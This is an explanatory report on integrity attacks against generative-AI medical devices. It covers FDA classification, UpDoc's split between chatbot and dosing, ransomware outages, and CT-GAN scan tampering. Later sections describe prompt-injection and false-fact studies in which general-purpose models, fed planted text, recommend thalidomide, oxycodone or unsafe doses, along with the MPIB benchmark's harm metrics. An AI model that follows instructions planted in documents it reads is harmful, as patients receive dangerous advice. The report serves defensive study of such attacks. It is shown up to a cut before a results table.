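# How cyber attacks on generative-AI medical devices can change clinical behaviour without stopping the device

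## What is a generative-AI medical device, and what can an attacker reach in it?

A generative-AI medical device is a product that meets the legal definition of a medical device and whose output or function depends on a generative AI model. Generative models compose new text, images or sound. Examples include software that drafts a radiology report from a chest X-ray and a voice agent that delivers talking therapy by telephone. Developers often build these products on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that another company may supply, and add their own instructions, medical documents and safety checks.

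Like other networked software, these devices are open to attack. A behaviour-altering attack deliberately changes a device's clinical behaviour while the device keeps operating. Clinical behaviour means the pattern of findings, advice and actions that the device produces for given patients. During such an attack, the screen looks normal and shows no error, but a patient receives the wrong recommendation.

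Security specialists classify the damage from an attack by three properties. Confidentiality means that data stay private, integrity means that data and functions stay unaltered, and availability means that people can use the system when they need it. A thief who copies patients' conversations breaches confidentiality, and ransomware that locks a hospital out of its software takes away availability. An attack that changes the device's behaviour breaches integrity and may leave the other two intact. Protecting integrity in conventional software mostly means protecting code and stored data. In a generative device, it also means protecting ordinary prose, such as a standing instruction, a guideline or a note in a patient's record, because that prose helps determine what the device does.

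### What the definition takes in and leaves out

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices based on their intended purpose, whatever technology they contain. According to FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a device includes any article that its maker intends for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Congress excluded certain software functions, such as those that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to any disease. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, adds that in a generative-AI device, the generative model must be "integral to the device's output or functionality". This means that the model plays a critical role in the device's primary functions or directly enables its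 output.

Much medical AI falls outside the definition of a medical device. Administrative functions are outside it, and FDA gave clinical documentation and insurance pre-authorisation as examples. General chatbots are outside it too, even though many people ask them medical questions. Some products can be close to the boundary. McCarty (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, suggested that professional use of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI unveiled in January 2026, could bring the company under FDA oversight. In September 2026, MedTech Dive described a generative-AI feature that the diabetes company Dexcom had added to its over-the-counter glucose sensors. The feature turns a wearer's data into wellness recommendations, and Dexcom said that it needed no premarket submission.

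Decision support for clinicians is harder to classify. FDA considers, among other things, whether the software supports a professional's judgment without replacing or directing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a conversational tool that starts with general information may become more directive as the exchange continues. A single product could therefore move closer to being regulated as a device during one conversation. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on these devices, which sets no policy, did not settle which functions count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

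Whether a product legally counts as a medical device determines who is responsible for its safety, but doesn't affect whether an attack works. A hospital's unregulated chatbot and an authorised device may run on the same foundation model, which FDA does not generally treat as a device itself. A weakness in that model can affect both products.

### One request, from question to advice

A hospital doctor might ask a device whether to restart a patient's blood thinner after an operation, typing the question and perhaps attaching a letter from another clinic. Earlier medical AI typically took structured data in a set format, whereas generative products can accept free text, images or a mixture, so a very wide range of material can enter the device.

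The device then adds its system instructions, the standing text in which the manufacturer specifies how the model should behave, for instance by answering only questions about medication and referring emergencies to a clinician. The doctor usually doesn't see this text. In the next step, called retrieval, the device looks up documents, in this case the patient's kidney results and a guideline on blood thinners, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input.

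All of this goes to the foundation model, which often runs on another company's servers and returns a draft. Output filters check the draft and may block or rewrite it, for example if it strays outside the device's purpose. The answer then appears on a screen, or the device acts on it. MedTech Spectrum's *UpDoc secures FDA clearance for patient-facing clinical AI platform* relays one company's example, in which its software detects that a diabetic patient's glucose is drifting, adjusts insulin within limits a physician has approved, triggers follow-up tests and writes the intervention into the health record.

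Different people control these steps, so they have different opportunities to interfere. In the table, an outsider has no more access than a patient or a member of the public. An insider works for the manufacturer or the hospital, or has stolen the login of someone who does. A supplier provides a model, a service or documents, and may cause harm deliberately or because an attacker has broken into its systems.

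| Step | Who controls it | What an outsider could alter | What an insider could alter | What a supplier could alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Patient or clinician | A letter or image that the user passes on | Forms or readings on their way to the device | Sensor readings or speech transcripts |
| System instructions | Manufacturer | Not the stored text, but possibly the model's adherence to it | The text itself | The text, if the supplier hosts it |
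| Retrieved records and guidelines | Hospital, publishers and manufacturer | Any source open to contributions, such as patient messages | Records, guidelines or the search rules | The content of a guideline or database |
| Foundation model | Its developer; the manufacturer selects and may adapt it | Public material that the developer later uses for training | The manufacturer's training data or its copy of the model | The model itself |
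| Output filters | Manufacturer or supplier | The form of harmful content, so that it passes the check | Thresholds and rules | The filtering service |
| Screen or action | Manufacturer and hospital | Little, without access to the network | The display, or what the device has permission to do | Connected ordering or record systems |

An outsider's best way to attack the device is through the text its model reads. The model receives the manufacturer's instructions, the retrieved passages and the doctor's question as one sequence. Developers train models to give the manufacturer's instructions priority, but this is learned behaviour and can fail. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in what the model reads so that it follows them instead of doing its intended task. Insiders and suppliers can also change the components themselves, for example by data poisoning,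 which means planting false or manipulated examples in the data from which a model learns.

The number of patients affected depends heavily on which step the attacker reaches. A doctored letter has an effect only when the device reads it. An edit to the system instructions can affect every user of the product, and a change to a foundation model can affect every product that relies on that version.

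Suppliers pose a particular problem because they have good reasons to change what they supply. Arnold & Porter list models, prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails among the components through which, in FDA's view, these devices evolve over time. An attacker would want to alter the same components, and a malicious change to a hosted model would reach the device by the same route as a routine update. Covington note that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device. However, the manufacturer may not learn at once that the underlying model has changed. Innolitics, a consultancy that takes medical software through FDA review, raised this problem with the agency in October 2024. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says the firm proposed repeating a performance test every night to detect unexpected changes to a cloud company's model, and asked whether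 that would be enough.

### Why the same input can give different answers

FDA described earlier, non-generative medical AI as generally reproducible, even where nobody could fully explain it. Generative products, by contrast, may give variable outputs for the same input by design. The reason lies in how a language model writes. It builds an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position the model gives every possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

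*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, *T*, controls how often it draws lower-scoring tokens. If three candidate words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent at a temperature of 1, and about 87, 12 and 2 per cent at 0.5. At the lower temperature, the software chooses the top-scoring word more often but still not always. Each chosen word affects the scores for the next, so an early difference between "restart" and "delay" can change the rest of the answer.

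Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness by making the software always take the top-scoring token. Small rounding differences on busy servers can still change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied. The output may also change when the doctor asks the same question but other parts of the input differ, such as a new laboratory result, a revised guideline or an earlier turn in the conversation.

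This variability is hard to manage partly because the manufacturer cannot write down every correct answer in advance. FDA observed that a generative chatbot may receive a combination of symptoms, laboratory values and history that nobody met during development. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 200-token answers is 100,000²⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Nearly all of those are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible answers to list, and two competent doctors might well choose different ones. FDA acknowledged in its discussion paper that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test, MedTech Dive reported. For questions with no single correct answer, the agency suggested comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a median clinician in practice, according to Innolitics.

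Tampering is harder to detect in a device's advice than in a stored file, which helps an attacker. Engineers can compare a file with a known good copy and find even a single changed character, but they have no such copy for the advice. If the device recommended restarting a patient's blood thinner yesterday and recommends delaying it today, the cause may be tampering, a new kidney result or randomness in how the model generates text.

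### Which devices FDA has authorised

Sources disagree on whether any generative-AI medical device has passed FDA review. In September 2026, MedTech Dive wrote that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. It quoted a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, as saying that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none yet with generative AI. Three months earlier, the California company UpDoc (2026) had announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models.

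FDA cleared UpDoc (K253281) on 23 December 2025. The published clearance letter and device summary (FDA, 2025) describe prescription software that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes and includes a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" that patients can speak or chat with. The terms "generative AI" and "language model" do not appear in those documents or in FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the product. FDA's public database classifies UpDoc as a drug-dose calculator.

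The clearance is certain, but the claim that the device uses a language model rests on the company's account. That account is credible. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) traces it to trade press reports in January 2024 that UpDoc's technology used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM, and to a later patent that describes configuring a language model for the purpose. A voice agent alone is weak evidence of a language model, since a Stanford trial tested one for insulin management in 2021 and 2022, before UpDoc made any public claim about language models. Innolitics also cautioned in June that the announcement might refer to a newer clearance, but by August it was citing K253281 as proof that a narrow language-model function could be cleared.

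The two positions are compatible if "integral" is read strictly. In UpDoc, a fixed calculation produces the dose, and patients can enter their data by hand without talking to the agent. A language model used only for the conversation would then be a convenience, and FDA could clear the product without counting it as generative AI-enabled. This is an inference. MedTech Dive quoted UpDoc's chief executive in the same article but reported no official comment on the company's clearance. As of late 2026, the latest official account is that FDA has authorised no generative-AI medical device, but FDA has cleared one product whose maker says a language model handles the conversation.

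Authorisation is a poor guide to exposure. FDA has admitted generative products to TEMPO, a pilot programme that exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. FDA has also granted breakthrough designation, a status for promising devices not yet authorised, to a pathology tool from Modella AI and to generative tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that draft chest X-ray reports.

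### How UpDoc separates conversation from dosing

UpDoc's design shows how much a manufacturer can limit what an attacker gains from the model. A clinician first sets the treatment plan in a web portal: the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then uses voice, chat or a keypad to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. A connected glucose meter can also send readings directly. A separate Clinical Service applies the clinician's rule to those data. It changes the dose by no more than 20 per cent at a time unless the clinician specifies otherwise. If a patient reports a symptom the plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* attributes the clearance to "keeping the model away from the decisions".

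The decisions still depend on facts that the model supplies. Innolitics argue that, because the model cannot invent a dose, the main risk in such a design is that it extracts or passes on the wrong facts. Suppose a patient reports a glucose level of 70 mg/dL, below a target range of 80 to 130, and a manipulated conversation layer records 170. The calculation would run correctly but favour a higher dose when the patient's glucose is already low. One false reading might have little effect on an average. If the falsification continued, three increases at the default limit would raise a 20-unit dose to 24, then 28.8, then about 34.6 units, up to the clinician's maximum dose. Increases can come as little as three days apart. The symptom lock also depends on the conversation layer, because an unrecorded symptom cannot trigger it.

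Patients can also receive their new instructions through the agent, so a correctly calculated dose could change before the agent speaks it. The app keeps a record of current instructions, which an attentive patient could compare with what the agent said. FDA listed cybersecurity and human-factors testing for the product but no clinical testing, and it published no separate security results for the conversational part.

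UpDoc's best protection is that its clinical content consists of numbers and yes-or-no answers. When the company adds a new source of data under its pre-approved plan for changes, FDA requires the imported values to match manually entered ones exactly. A paragraph of advice can't be tested that way. Steptoe expects the companies that follow to let the model make a little more of the decision with each new product. As they do, it will be possible to check less of what reaches the patient exactly.

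## How does changing a device's output differ from stopping the device?

The cyber attacks that hospitals know best stop something from working. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment for the key. Attackers can also target a single patient's device. Jamming drowns out a radio signal, so that a glucose sensor, for example, can no longer reach the insulin pump that relies on it. In a battery-drain attack, repeated wireless requests keep an implant's radio running until the battery is empty. These attacks on availability do harm because a patient or clinician has to manage without a device or data they need.

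### What staff do when they know the computers are down

On 13 October 2021, ransomware locked the staff of Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed hospital in Israel, out of all their computer systems. Abbou, Kessel and colleagues report in *When all computers shut down* (2024) that a server flagged the attack immediately and that the hospital cut its internet access to limit the damage. Staff could not see patients' histories, and wards no longer had a list of their patients.

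The hospital postponed all elective procedures, and ambulance crews took patients with mild and moderate injuries elsewhere when they could. Doctors wrote their orders by hand. The laboratory ran only critical tests. Staff labelled the tubes with handwritten stickers, carried them to the laboratory and waited for the results by telephone. Radiologists assessed smartphone photographs of scans. Two midwives checked the identity of every newborn. The hospital also minimised transfusions because a labelling mistake was more likely without records of blood types.

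These measures kept the hospital open, but surgeons performed an average of 143 operations a week over the eight weeks after the attack, compared with 243 in the same period of 2019. The share of occupied beds fell from 83 to 64 per cent and emergency visits fell by 16 per cent, though heart catheterisations and births did not change significantly. The pandemic may account for some of the difference between the two years. The laboratory system came back in the first week after the attack, the image archive in the second and patient records in the fourth, while e-mail took eight weeks.

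All of these workarounds depended on staff knowing that their systems were down. Doctors can order a new test or delay a transfusion when they know a blood type is missing, but they have no reason to do either when a working screen shows the wrong blood type.

### Tampering with results before generative AI

Well before companies began building devices on language models, researchers had shown how to corrupt medical results without stopping the equipment. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) altered three-dimensional CT scans of the lungs to add or remove signs of cancer. Their tool used a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes while a second learns to spot them, until the fakes are hard to tell from real images. The tool redrew a small part of the lung in the scan to match the tissue around it.

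Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, took part without knowing about the tampering. Each read 80 scans: 30 with cancer added, 30 with cancer removed and 20 untouched, 10 of which showed real cancer. They diagnosed cancer in 99 per cent of the patients with fake tumours. They judged 94 per cent of the patients with removed tumours to be healthy, although the paper's patient-by-patient table gives 81 of 90 readings, or 90 per cent. They made one mistake in 60 readings of the untouched scans, so poor skill does not explain the result. They thought a third of the fake cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. When the researchers asked afterwards whether anything had looked abnormal, one radiologist recalled some noise in one image.

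The researchers then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans, half of them altered. The fake tumours still fooled them 60 per cent of the time, and the removals fooled them 87 per cent of the time. Their judgments about whether a tumour had been removed were right only 39 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The warning helped more with added tumours, perhaps because a radiologist can inspect a tumour that looks suspicious.

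When software used the cruder method of pasting ready-made tumours into ten scans, the radiologist who examined them identified every fake. The experiment was small, and its percentages may not hold for today's image generators, which have changed since 2019. The team also tested access in practice. With a hospital's permission, they hid a small computer in a CT scanner room and intercepted scans of a medical dummy on their way to the archive.

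The altered scans also fooled a prize-winning cancer-detection program, which reported cancer in all 30 scans with fake tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 scans from which tumours had been removed. Security researchers call this kind of attack false data injection, because the attacker leaves the model unchanged but feeds it false readings, which lead it to a wrong result. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, consider it the easiest attack on such devices to carry out and the hardest to detect. Many devices take readings from sensors, phones and cameras made by other companies, so an attacker may only need to break into the least secure of these. The team judged 11 of 15 devices susceptible, based on published descriptions and known vulnerabilities, but did not test attacks on the products.

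*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated false data injection attack on an app that advises people with diabetes on insulin. A sensor regularly sends the patient's glucose level to the app, and a machine-learning model predicts the level 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The simulated attacker altered the sensor's readings in transit so that the model would predict high glucose in a patient whose level was normal or low. A patient who trusted that prediction would take unnecessary insulin, which can be fatal. The commercial app's algorithm is secret, so the researchers used a published model instead and tested it on recorded data from six people with type 1 diabetes.

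The attack's success varied widely between patients. When glucose was actually low, the attack produced a false prediction of high glucose in 28 per cent of cases for one patient and in every case for another, using the threshold for the hours after a meal. With the lower threshold for a fasting patient, the range was 72 to 100 per cent. This variation means that a manufacturer can't test the attack on one patient's data and assume that the result holds for others. The high rates are less informative, because a model that receives high readings should predict high glucose. The researchers did not intercept a real sensor's signal, and they knew of no reported attack on a real glucose-management system.

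Manufacturers have trouble foreseeing these routes because patients and hospitals often choose the sensors and phones themselves. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches for the routes while a device is still being designed. The tool uses the documentation to list the technologies in the device and its accessories, then looks up their known security flaws in a public database. A language model selects the flaws that would let someone alter the data reaching the device's own model and outlines how an attack might unfold. The tool focuses on integrity, so it discards flaws that would only leak data or stop the device.

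The researchers tried SAMD on five FDA-cleared machine-learning devices, including an insulin-dose calculator and a system that detects diabetic eye disease. SAMD retrieved 165 flaws and flagged 57. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 36, so more than a third of the warnings were false alarms. Of the confirmed flaws, 14 had no patch yet. The researchers then used two other language models to judge the attack outlines for the 36 confirmed flaws. The reported accuracy of 95.3 per cent is an average across devices, so a device with one flaw counts as much as one with 17. Across all 36 outlines, about 32 were correct in every step. Nobody carried out the attacks, so the results identify routes worth closing but don't show how often an attacker would succeed.

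### The two kinds of attack compared

| Point of comparison | The attacker stops the device | The attacker alters its output |
|---|---|---|
| Visible signal | Locked screens or missing results | Normal-looking results |
| Time to discovery | Usually short in a hospital; possibly longer for an implant | Open-ended |
| Fallback procedure | Paper, telephone, other hospitals | The same options exist, but nothing prompts staff to use them |
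| Number of patients affected | Usually everyone who depends on the system | Anywhere from one chosen patient to every user |
| Ease of reversal | Weeks or months of rebuilding after a large attack | Repair may be quick, but staff must also trace past decisions |
| Evidence left behind | Encrypted files, often with a message from the attacker | Perhaps an edited record or an unusual login |

The difference in visible signs between stopping a device and changing its output is greatest in a hospital, where a locked system affects hundreds of people at once, and smaller for a patient at home. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (Straw, Polamarasetty and Jaafar, 2026) models attacks by abusive partners and carers on worn and implanted devices. It links loss of availability to glucose emergencies and to slower harms such as destabilised mood. A patient whose brain stimulator has stopped might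 blame the illness rather than the device for some time.

Published studies give little idea of how long silent tampering takes to discover. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of real attacks. The harms it describes in emergency care, cancer treatment, surgery and maternity care came mainly from lost systems and the resulting delays, with some from leaked data. Silent tampering may be rare, but the literature would look much the same if it went unnoticed, because a case study can only describe an attack that somebody has recognised.

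Attacks that make systems unavailable have affected many patients. On 3 June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for hospitals in south-east London. By 22 September, the two most affected hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 elective procedures, according to provisional figures in NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). Blood tests that once took an hour could take up to six, a consultant said in BBC News' *Hospitals grapple with aftermath of cyber attack*. One patient died unexpectedly during the disruption, and the trust listed a long wait for a blood test result among the causes, according to BBC News' *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. Such attacks can also crowd emergency departments at neighbouring hospitals, where patients go instead.

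An attacker who alters results can choose how many patients to affect. In the hospital networks that Mirsky and colleagues describe, controlling the central image archive gives access to every scan, while controlling one radiologist's computer gives access to only some. A wider attack is easier to notice. If a hospital's lung cancer diagnoses doubled in a week, somebody would probably ask why, but one false diagnosis would stand out less.

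Recovering from an outage can be slow. By the sixteenth week after the Synnovis attack, the two trusts were postponing only 11 appointments and procedures a week, but the blood service took longer to recover. NHS England had appealed to the public for blood donations, and Fortune (2024) reported that King's College Hospital, one of the two trusts, also asked its own staff to donate. Digital Health's *Blood transfusion IT systems restored at Guy’s and St Thomas’* (2024) reports that Guy's and St Thomas', the other trust, announced in October that it could again issue all blood groups. Staff may also have to recheck work they did during the outage. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?*, an account of attacks on radiotherapy departments, describes a clinic that planned treatments on a temporary system and then revalidated those plans on the restored one.

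In an outage, the hospital knows roughly when the trouble began. After silent tampering, the hospital must find out when the changes began before it can tell which backup is clean and which patients to recall. Restoring the right file takes minutes, but unnecessary lung surgery can't be reversed.

Attackers who want a ransom have to make themselves known to the victim. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes an October 2020 attack in which the attackers encrypted more than 1,300 servers at a US hospital network and left their contact details in a text file. Someone who secretly changes a device's output has good reason to leave no message. CT scanners could digitally sign their images, which would expose any later change, but in 2019 Mirsky and colleagues had not seen an image archive that used such signatures. Investigators can also overlook medical devices, as forensic practitioners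 routinely did when Straw and colleagues staged a simulated abuse case. An abuser who already has the patient's password is even harder to trace, because the device's log may show only an authorised user changing a setting.

### What generative AI adds

The experiments on CT scans and glucose readings involved devices built for one task, so the effect of generative AI has to be inferred from how the technology works. The clearest difference is that ordinary language can act as a command to a generative device. A forged scan can make a cancer detector report a tumour, but the detector still only looks for tumours. A sentence hidden in a referral letter might change a generative device's task, for instance by making it leave drug interactions out of its advice.

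Conventional software has a related weakness, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and badly written software runs it. Programmers can prevent this with strict rules that separate commands from data. A language model can separate them only by using what it learned in training. Attacking a language model also takes less technical skill, but this is a difference of degree, since an abusive partner with access to an insulin app also needs very little.

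Both generative and older devices can produce convincing wrong output. Experienced radiologists have mistaken fake tumours for real ones, and a wrong insulin dose of 24 units looks as credible as a correct dose of 20. A generative device can also support altered advice with a fluent explanation that cites the patient's real kidney results, but a longer answer gives clinicians more to check, if they take the time.

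One change to a generative device can affect many clinical tasks. Mirsky and colleagues trained separate networks to add and remove lung tumours, and each did only its own task. In a general-purpose device, a single edit to the system instructions that played down the risk of bleeding could distort advice about blood thinners, painkillers and surgery. An attack on the central image archive could already reach many patients at once, but affecting many kinds of decision is newer and depends on the product. UpDoc, for example, uses a fixed calculation for doses, so tampering with its conversational agent can distort far fewer decisions.

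Normal variation makes tampering harder to detect in both older and generative devices. Patients differ, and sensors often fail. Mitra and colleagues cite an analysis of reported adverse events involving machine-learning devices, which found that more than 80 per cent concerned problems with capturing data. Staff could easily mistake a reading falsified by an attacker for one of these everyday faults. If engineers suspect the model itself, they can usually test an older one by giving it a stored input and checking that the answer is the same as before. That test proves little with a generative device, because its answers to the same input normally vary, and this variation can hide a change to the device.

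### When one attack does both

An attacker can hold a hospital to ransom without encrypting anything. Mirsky and colleagues describe a scenario in which the attacker alters a few scans and then demands payment to reveal which ones. The hospital would still have all its scans but could not safely rely on any of them until someone had checked them, so a few altered scans could put the whole archive out of use. A manufacturer that finds an unauthorised edit in a device's system instructions has a similar problem, because it may have to switch the device off while it works out which advice was wrong.

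Outages also corrupt information, even when the attacker doesn't intend it. In the hospital attacks that Straw and colleagues reviewed, laboratory staff reported more specimens with the wrong name or case number, and some clinicians had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. Hillel Yaffe kept running with handwritten labels and telephoned results, which carry the same kind of risk.

A partial outage could directly change a generative device's advice. Suppose a doctor asks about restarting a patient's blood thinner while an attacker is blocking only the connection the device uses to retrieve kidney results. If the device stops and reports the fault, the doctor knows to look up the results. If the manufacturer has designed it to answer with whatever information it has, the doctor receives advice that doesn't account for the patient's kidney function, and the screen shows no error.

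## How can text or images that the device reads change its advice?

Adding a sentence to what a device reads can change its advice, just as a missing kidney result can. Generative devices read messages, records, guidelines and images, and anyone who can add to one of these may be able to influence the answer. In prompt injection, the attacker adds instructions for the model to follow. An attacker can also add a false fact, such as an invented kidney result, from which the model draws its usual conclusions.

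### Why models cannot fully separate instructions from data

The model receives the manufacturer's instructions, the user's question and any documents as a single sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, but these are also tokens, and the model's scores for the next word depend on the whole sequence. Nothing in the calculation prevents the model from following instructions in a retrieved letter.

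Suppose the model is partway through a sentence about a drug, and the two most likely next words are "avoid" and "continue". If "avoid" scores 2 points higher, the software will choose it about 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. If an attacker plants a sentence that raises the score of "continue" by 3 points, that falls to 27 per cent. Training can make such sentences less effective, but developers cannot rule out that some wording will still have an effect.

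Medical documents make the separation harder because they are full of legitimate instructions. A guideline tells clinicians to stop one drug before starting another, and a discharge letter asks the family doctor to repeat a blood test. A device that ignored every instruction in its documents would be little use, so the model has to distinguish instructions about the patient's care from instructions meant to redirect the device. An attacker can make them harder to tell apart by writing in the style of a guideline.

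Prompt injection is direct when the user types the instructions and indirect when they are hidden in other content, such as a document or an image. Unlike a direct attack, an indirect one can happen without the user's knowledge, for example when a doctor asks about a patient whose record includes a letter containing hidden instructions.

### Instructions added to a user's message

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested what happens when somebody adds instructions to a patient's message before it reaches the model. They wrote 12 scenarios in which an attacker wants the model to recommend something unsuitable. In the mildest, the attacker wants it to recommend red ginseng for diabetes or high blood pressure, which might lead a patient to delay proper treatment. In others, the attacker wants it to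 recommend the opioid oxycodone for a cough, headache or toothache. One of the most dangerous scenarios is a recommendation of thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, lightweight models of a kind common in health services with limited resources. Each simulated conversation had six turns, and the attack came in the third, when the patient asked for treatment. In some scenarios, the added text used the patient's own details to make the product seem reasonable. In the more dangerous ones, it included made-up research summaries or guideline extracts attributed to reputable bodies. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the unsafe product in its next reply. The researchers ran every scenario on each model three times with the attack and three times without it, for a total of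 216 conversations.

With the attack, the models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4 per cent), compared with 4 of 108 without it. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini made it every time, and Claude made it in 30 of 36 conversations. Claude refused all three times to recommend thalidomide to the pregnant patient. However, the paper's totals imply that it failed every time in another pregnancy scenario, which promoted methotrexate with ginseng. Methotrexate can also cause birth defects. Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude's safeguards may include a keyword filter, which would explain why it blocked the more notorious drug.

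The patient then asked about safety, and the unsafe recommendation was still present in the sixth turn of 69 per cent of conversations. Asan Medical Center's *Most Commercial AI Systems Compromised by Malicious Attacks* (2026), a press release, puts the figure above 80 per cent for all three models, but the paper reports 86 per cent for Gemini, 83 for GPT-4o-mini and 39 for Claude.

In October 2025, the team repeated the thalidomide scenario on three then-flagship models. This version simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that added hidden instructions to the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four. In the fifth, Claude's answers first showed the influence of the hidden text and then corrected it. Five runs are too few to give a precise rate. A model that failed half the time would still have about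 a 3 per cent chance of failing all five runs, so the true failure rates for GPT-5 and Gemini were probably high but not necessarily close to 100 per cent.

An attacker whose code can rewrite a patient's message in the browser can often also rewrite the answer on the screen, without involving the model. Using prompt injection instead mainly saves the attacker from having to write the advice, because the model produces fluent text that fits the patient's details and follow-up questions. The altered answer would also appear in the manufacturer's logs, where it could pass for an ordinary device error.

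The experiment tested general-purpose models with no clinician present. A finished device might have an output filter that blocks recommendations of thalidomide for any pregnant patient. Such a filter would work less well for oxycodone or ginseng, which some patients have a legitimate reason to take.

### Commands and false facts in a patient's record

An attacker could put a command in a patient's record without controlling anyone's browser, because records collect text from many sources, including other clinics, laboratories and patients themselves. A command in a referral letter could stay there unnoticed until a doctor asked the device about that patient, perhaps months later. Lee and colleagues warn that an attacker could manipulate advice this way without privileged access, although they did not test it.

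A false statement can do similar damage without containing a command. Suppose a letter says that a patient's kidneys work normally when they are failing. A device that reads the letter may recommend a full dose of a drug that the kidneys can't clear. Better training against prompt injection would not help, because the model has followed its instructions and applied the right dosing rule. Software that scans documents for suspicious commands would also miss the false sentence, because it looks like the true ones around it.

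*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) measured how readily models accept false details. The researchers used 300 simulated, physician-checked cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Six models produced 5,400 answers, and the researchers counted an answer as a failure if it elaborated on the invented detail.

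The models accepted the invented detail in 50 to 82 per cent of cases. A prompt designed to discourage such errors cut the average rate from 66 to 44 per cent. GPT-4o performed best, and the prompt cut its rate from 53 to 23 per cent. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, so random word choice was not the main cause.

These rates describe an older generation of models, as GPT-4o dates from 2024. They could overstate the danger to patients, because a model that elaborates on a made-up test result may still recommend the right treatment. They could also understate it, because a well-informed model has some chance of recognising an invented test, and an attacker would do better to give a false value for a real one. If a letter falsely reports normal kidney function, a prompt that tells the model to be careful can't reveal the patient's true result. The device would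 need to compare the letter with the laboratory's own record.

Failure rates also give equal weight to trivial and dangerous errors. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) note that a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do quite different things. They asked five models 100 orthodontic questions, including 45 about things that do not exist, and sorted the errors by their likely consequences. The same concern shaped a much larger test of prompt injection.

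### Altered guidelines and how to count harm

An altered guideline can affect more people than an altered record because a device may retrieve the guideline for every patient with the same condition. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) presents a benchmark, or standard test set, that covers both direct attacks, which are in users' questions, and indirect attacks, which are in retrieved documents. Of its 9,697 items, 644 contain a direct attack and 582 an indirect one. The rest are ordinary or ambiguous medical questions that show how models behave without an attack.

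Many of MPIB's indirect attacks contain false facts rather than commands. Some present weak evidence as proof or an outdated finding as the latest advice. Others remove a safety warning or slightly increase a dose. The benchmark classes all of these as prompt injection, so its results for indirect attacks combine the effects of false facts and commands.

For each answer to an attack, a second language model acts as judge and gives a severity score from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means that the answer could mislead someone, 3 means that it could cause serious harm, and 4 means a critical or catastrophic error. The benchmark then calculates the share of answers at or above a threshold *k*:

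rate(*k*) = (number of answers with severity ≥ *k*) / (number of attacks)

This is the attack success rate when *k* = 2, and the rate of severe harm, which the researchers call the Clinical Harm Event Rate, when *k* = 3.

An invented example shows why both the attack success rate and the severe-harm rate are useful. Suppose two devices each face five attacks. The first exaggerates the benefits of a harmless supplement in four of them and resists the fifth, for scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0. The second resists three attacks but tells one patient with stroke symptoms to rest at home and gives another a dangerous dose, for scores of 4, 3, 0, 0 and 0. The first device has an attack success rate of 80 per cent, twice that of the second. But its severe-harm rate is zero, compared with 40 per cent for the second, so a hospital that compared only attack success would buy the more dangerous device.

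The researchers tested 13 models that anyone can download and, in July 2026, ran a smaller check on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the rates for some of these models without added defences.

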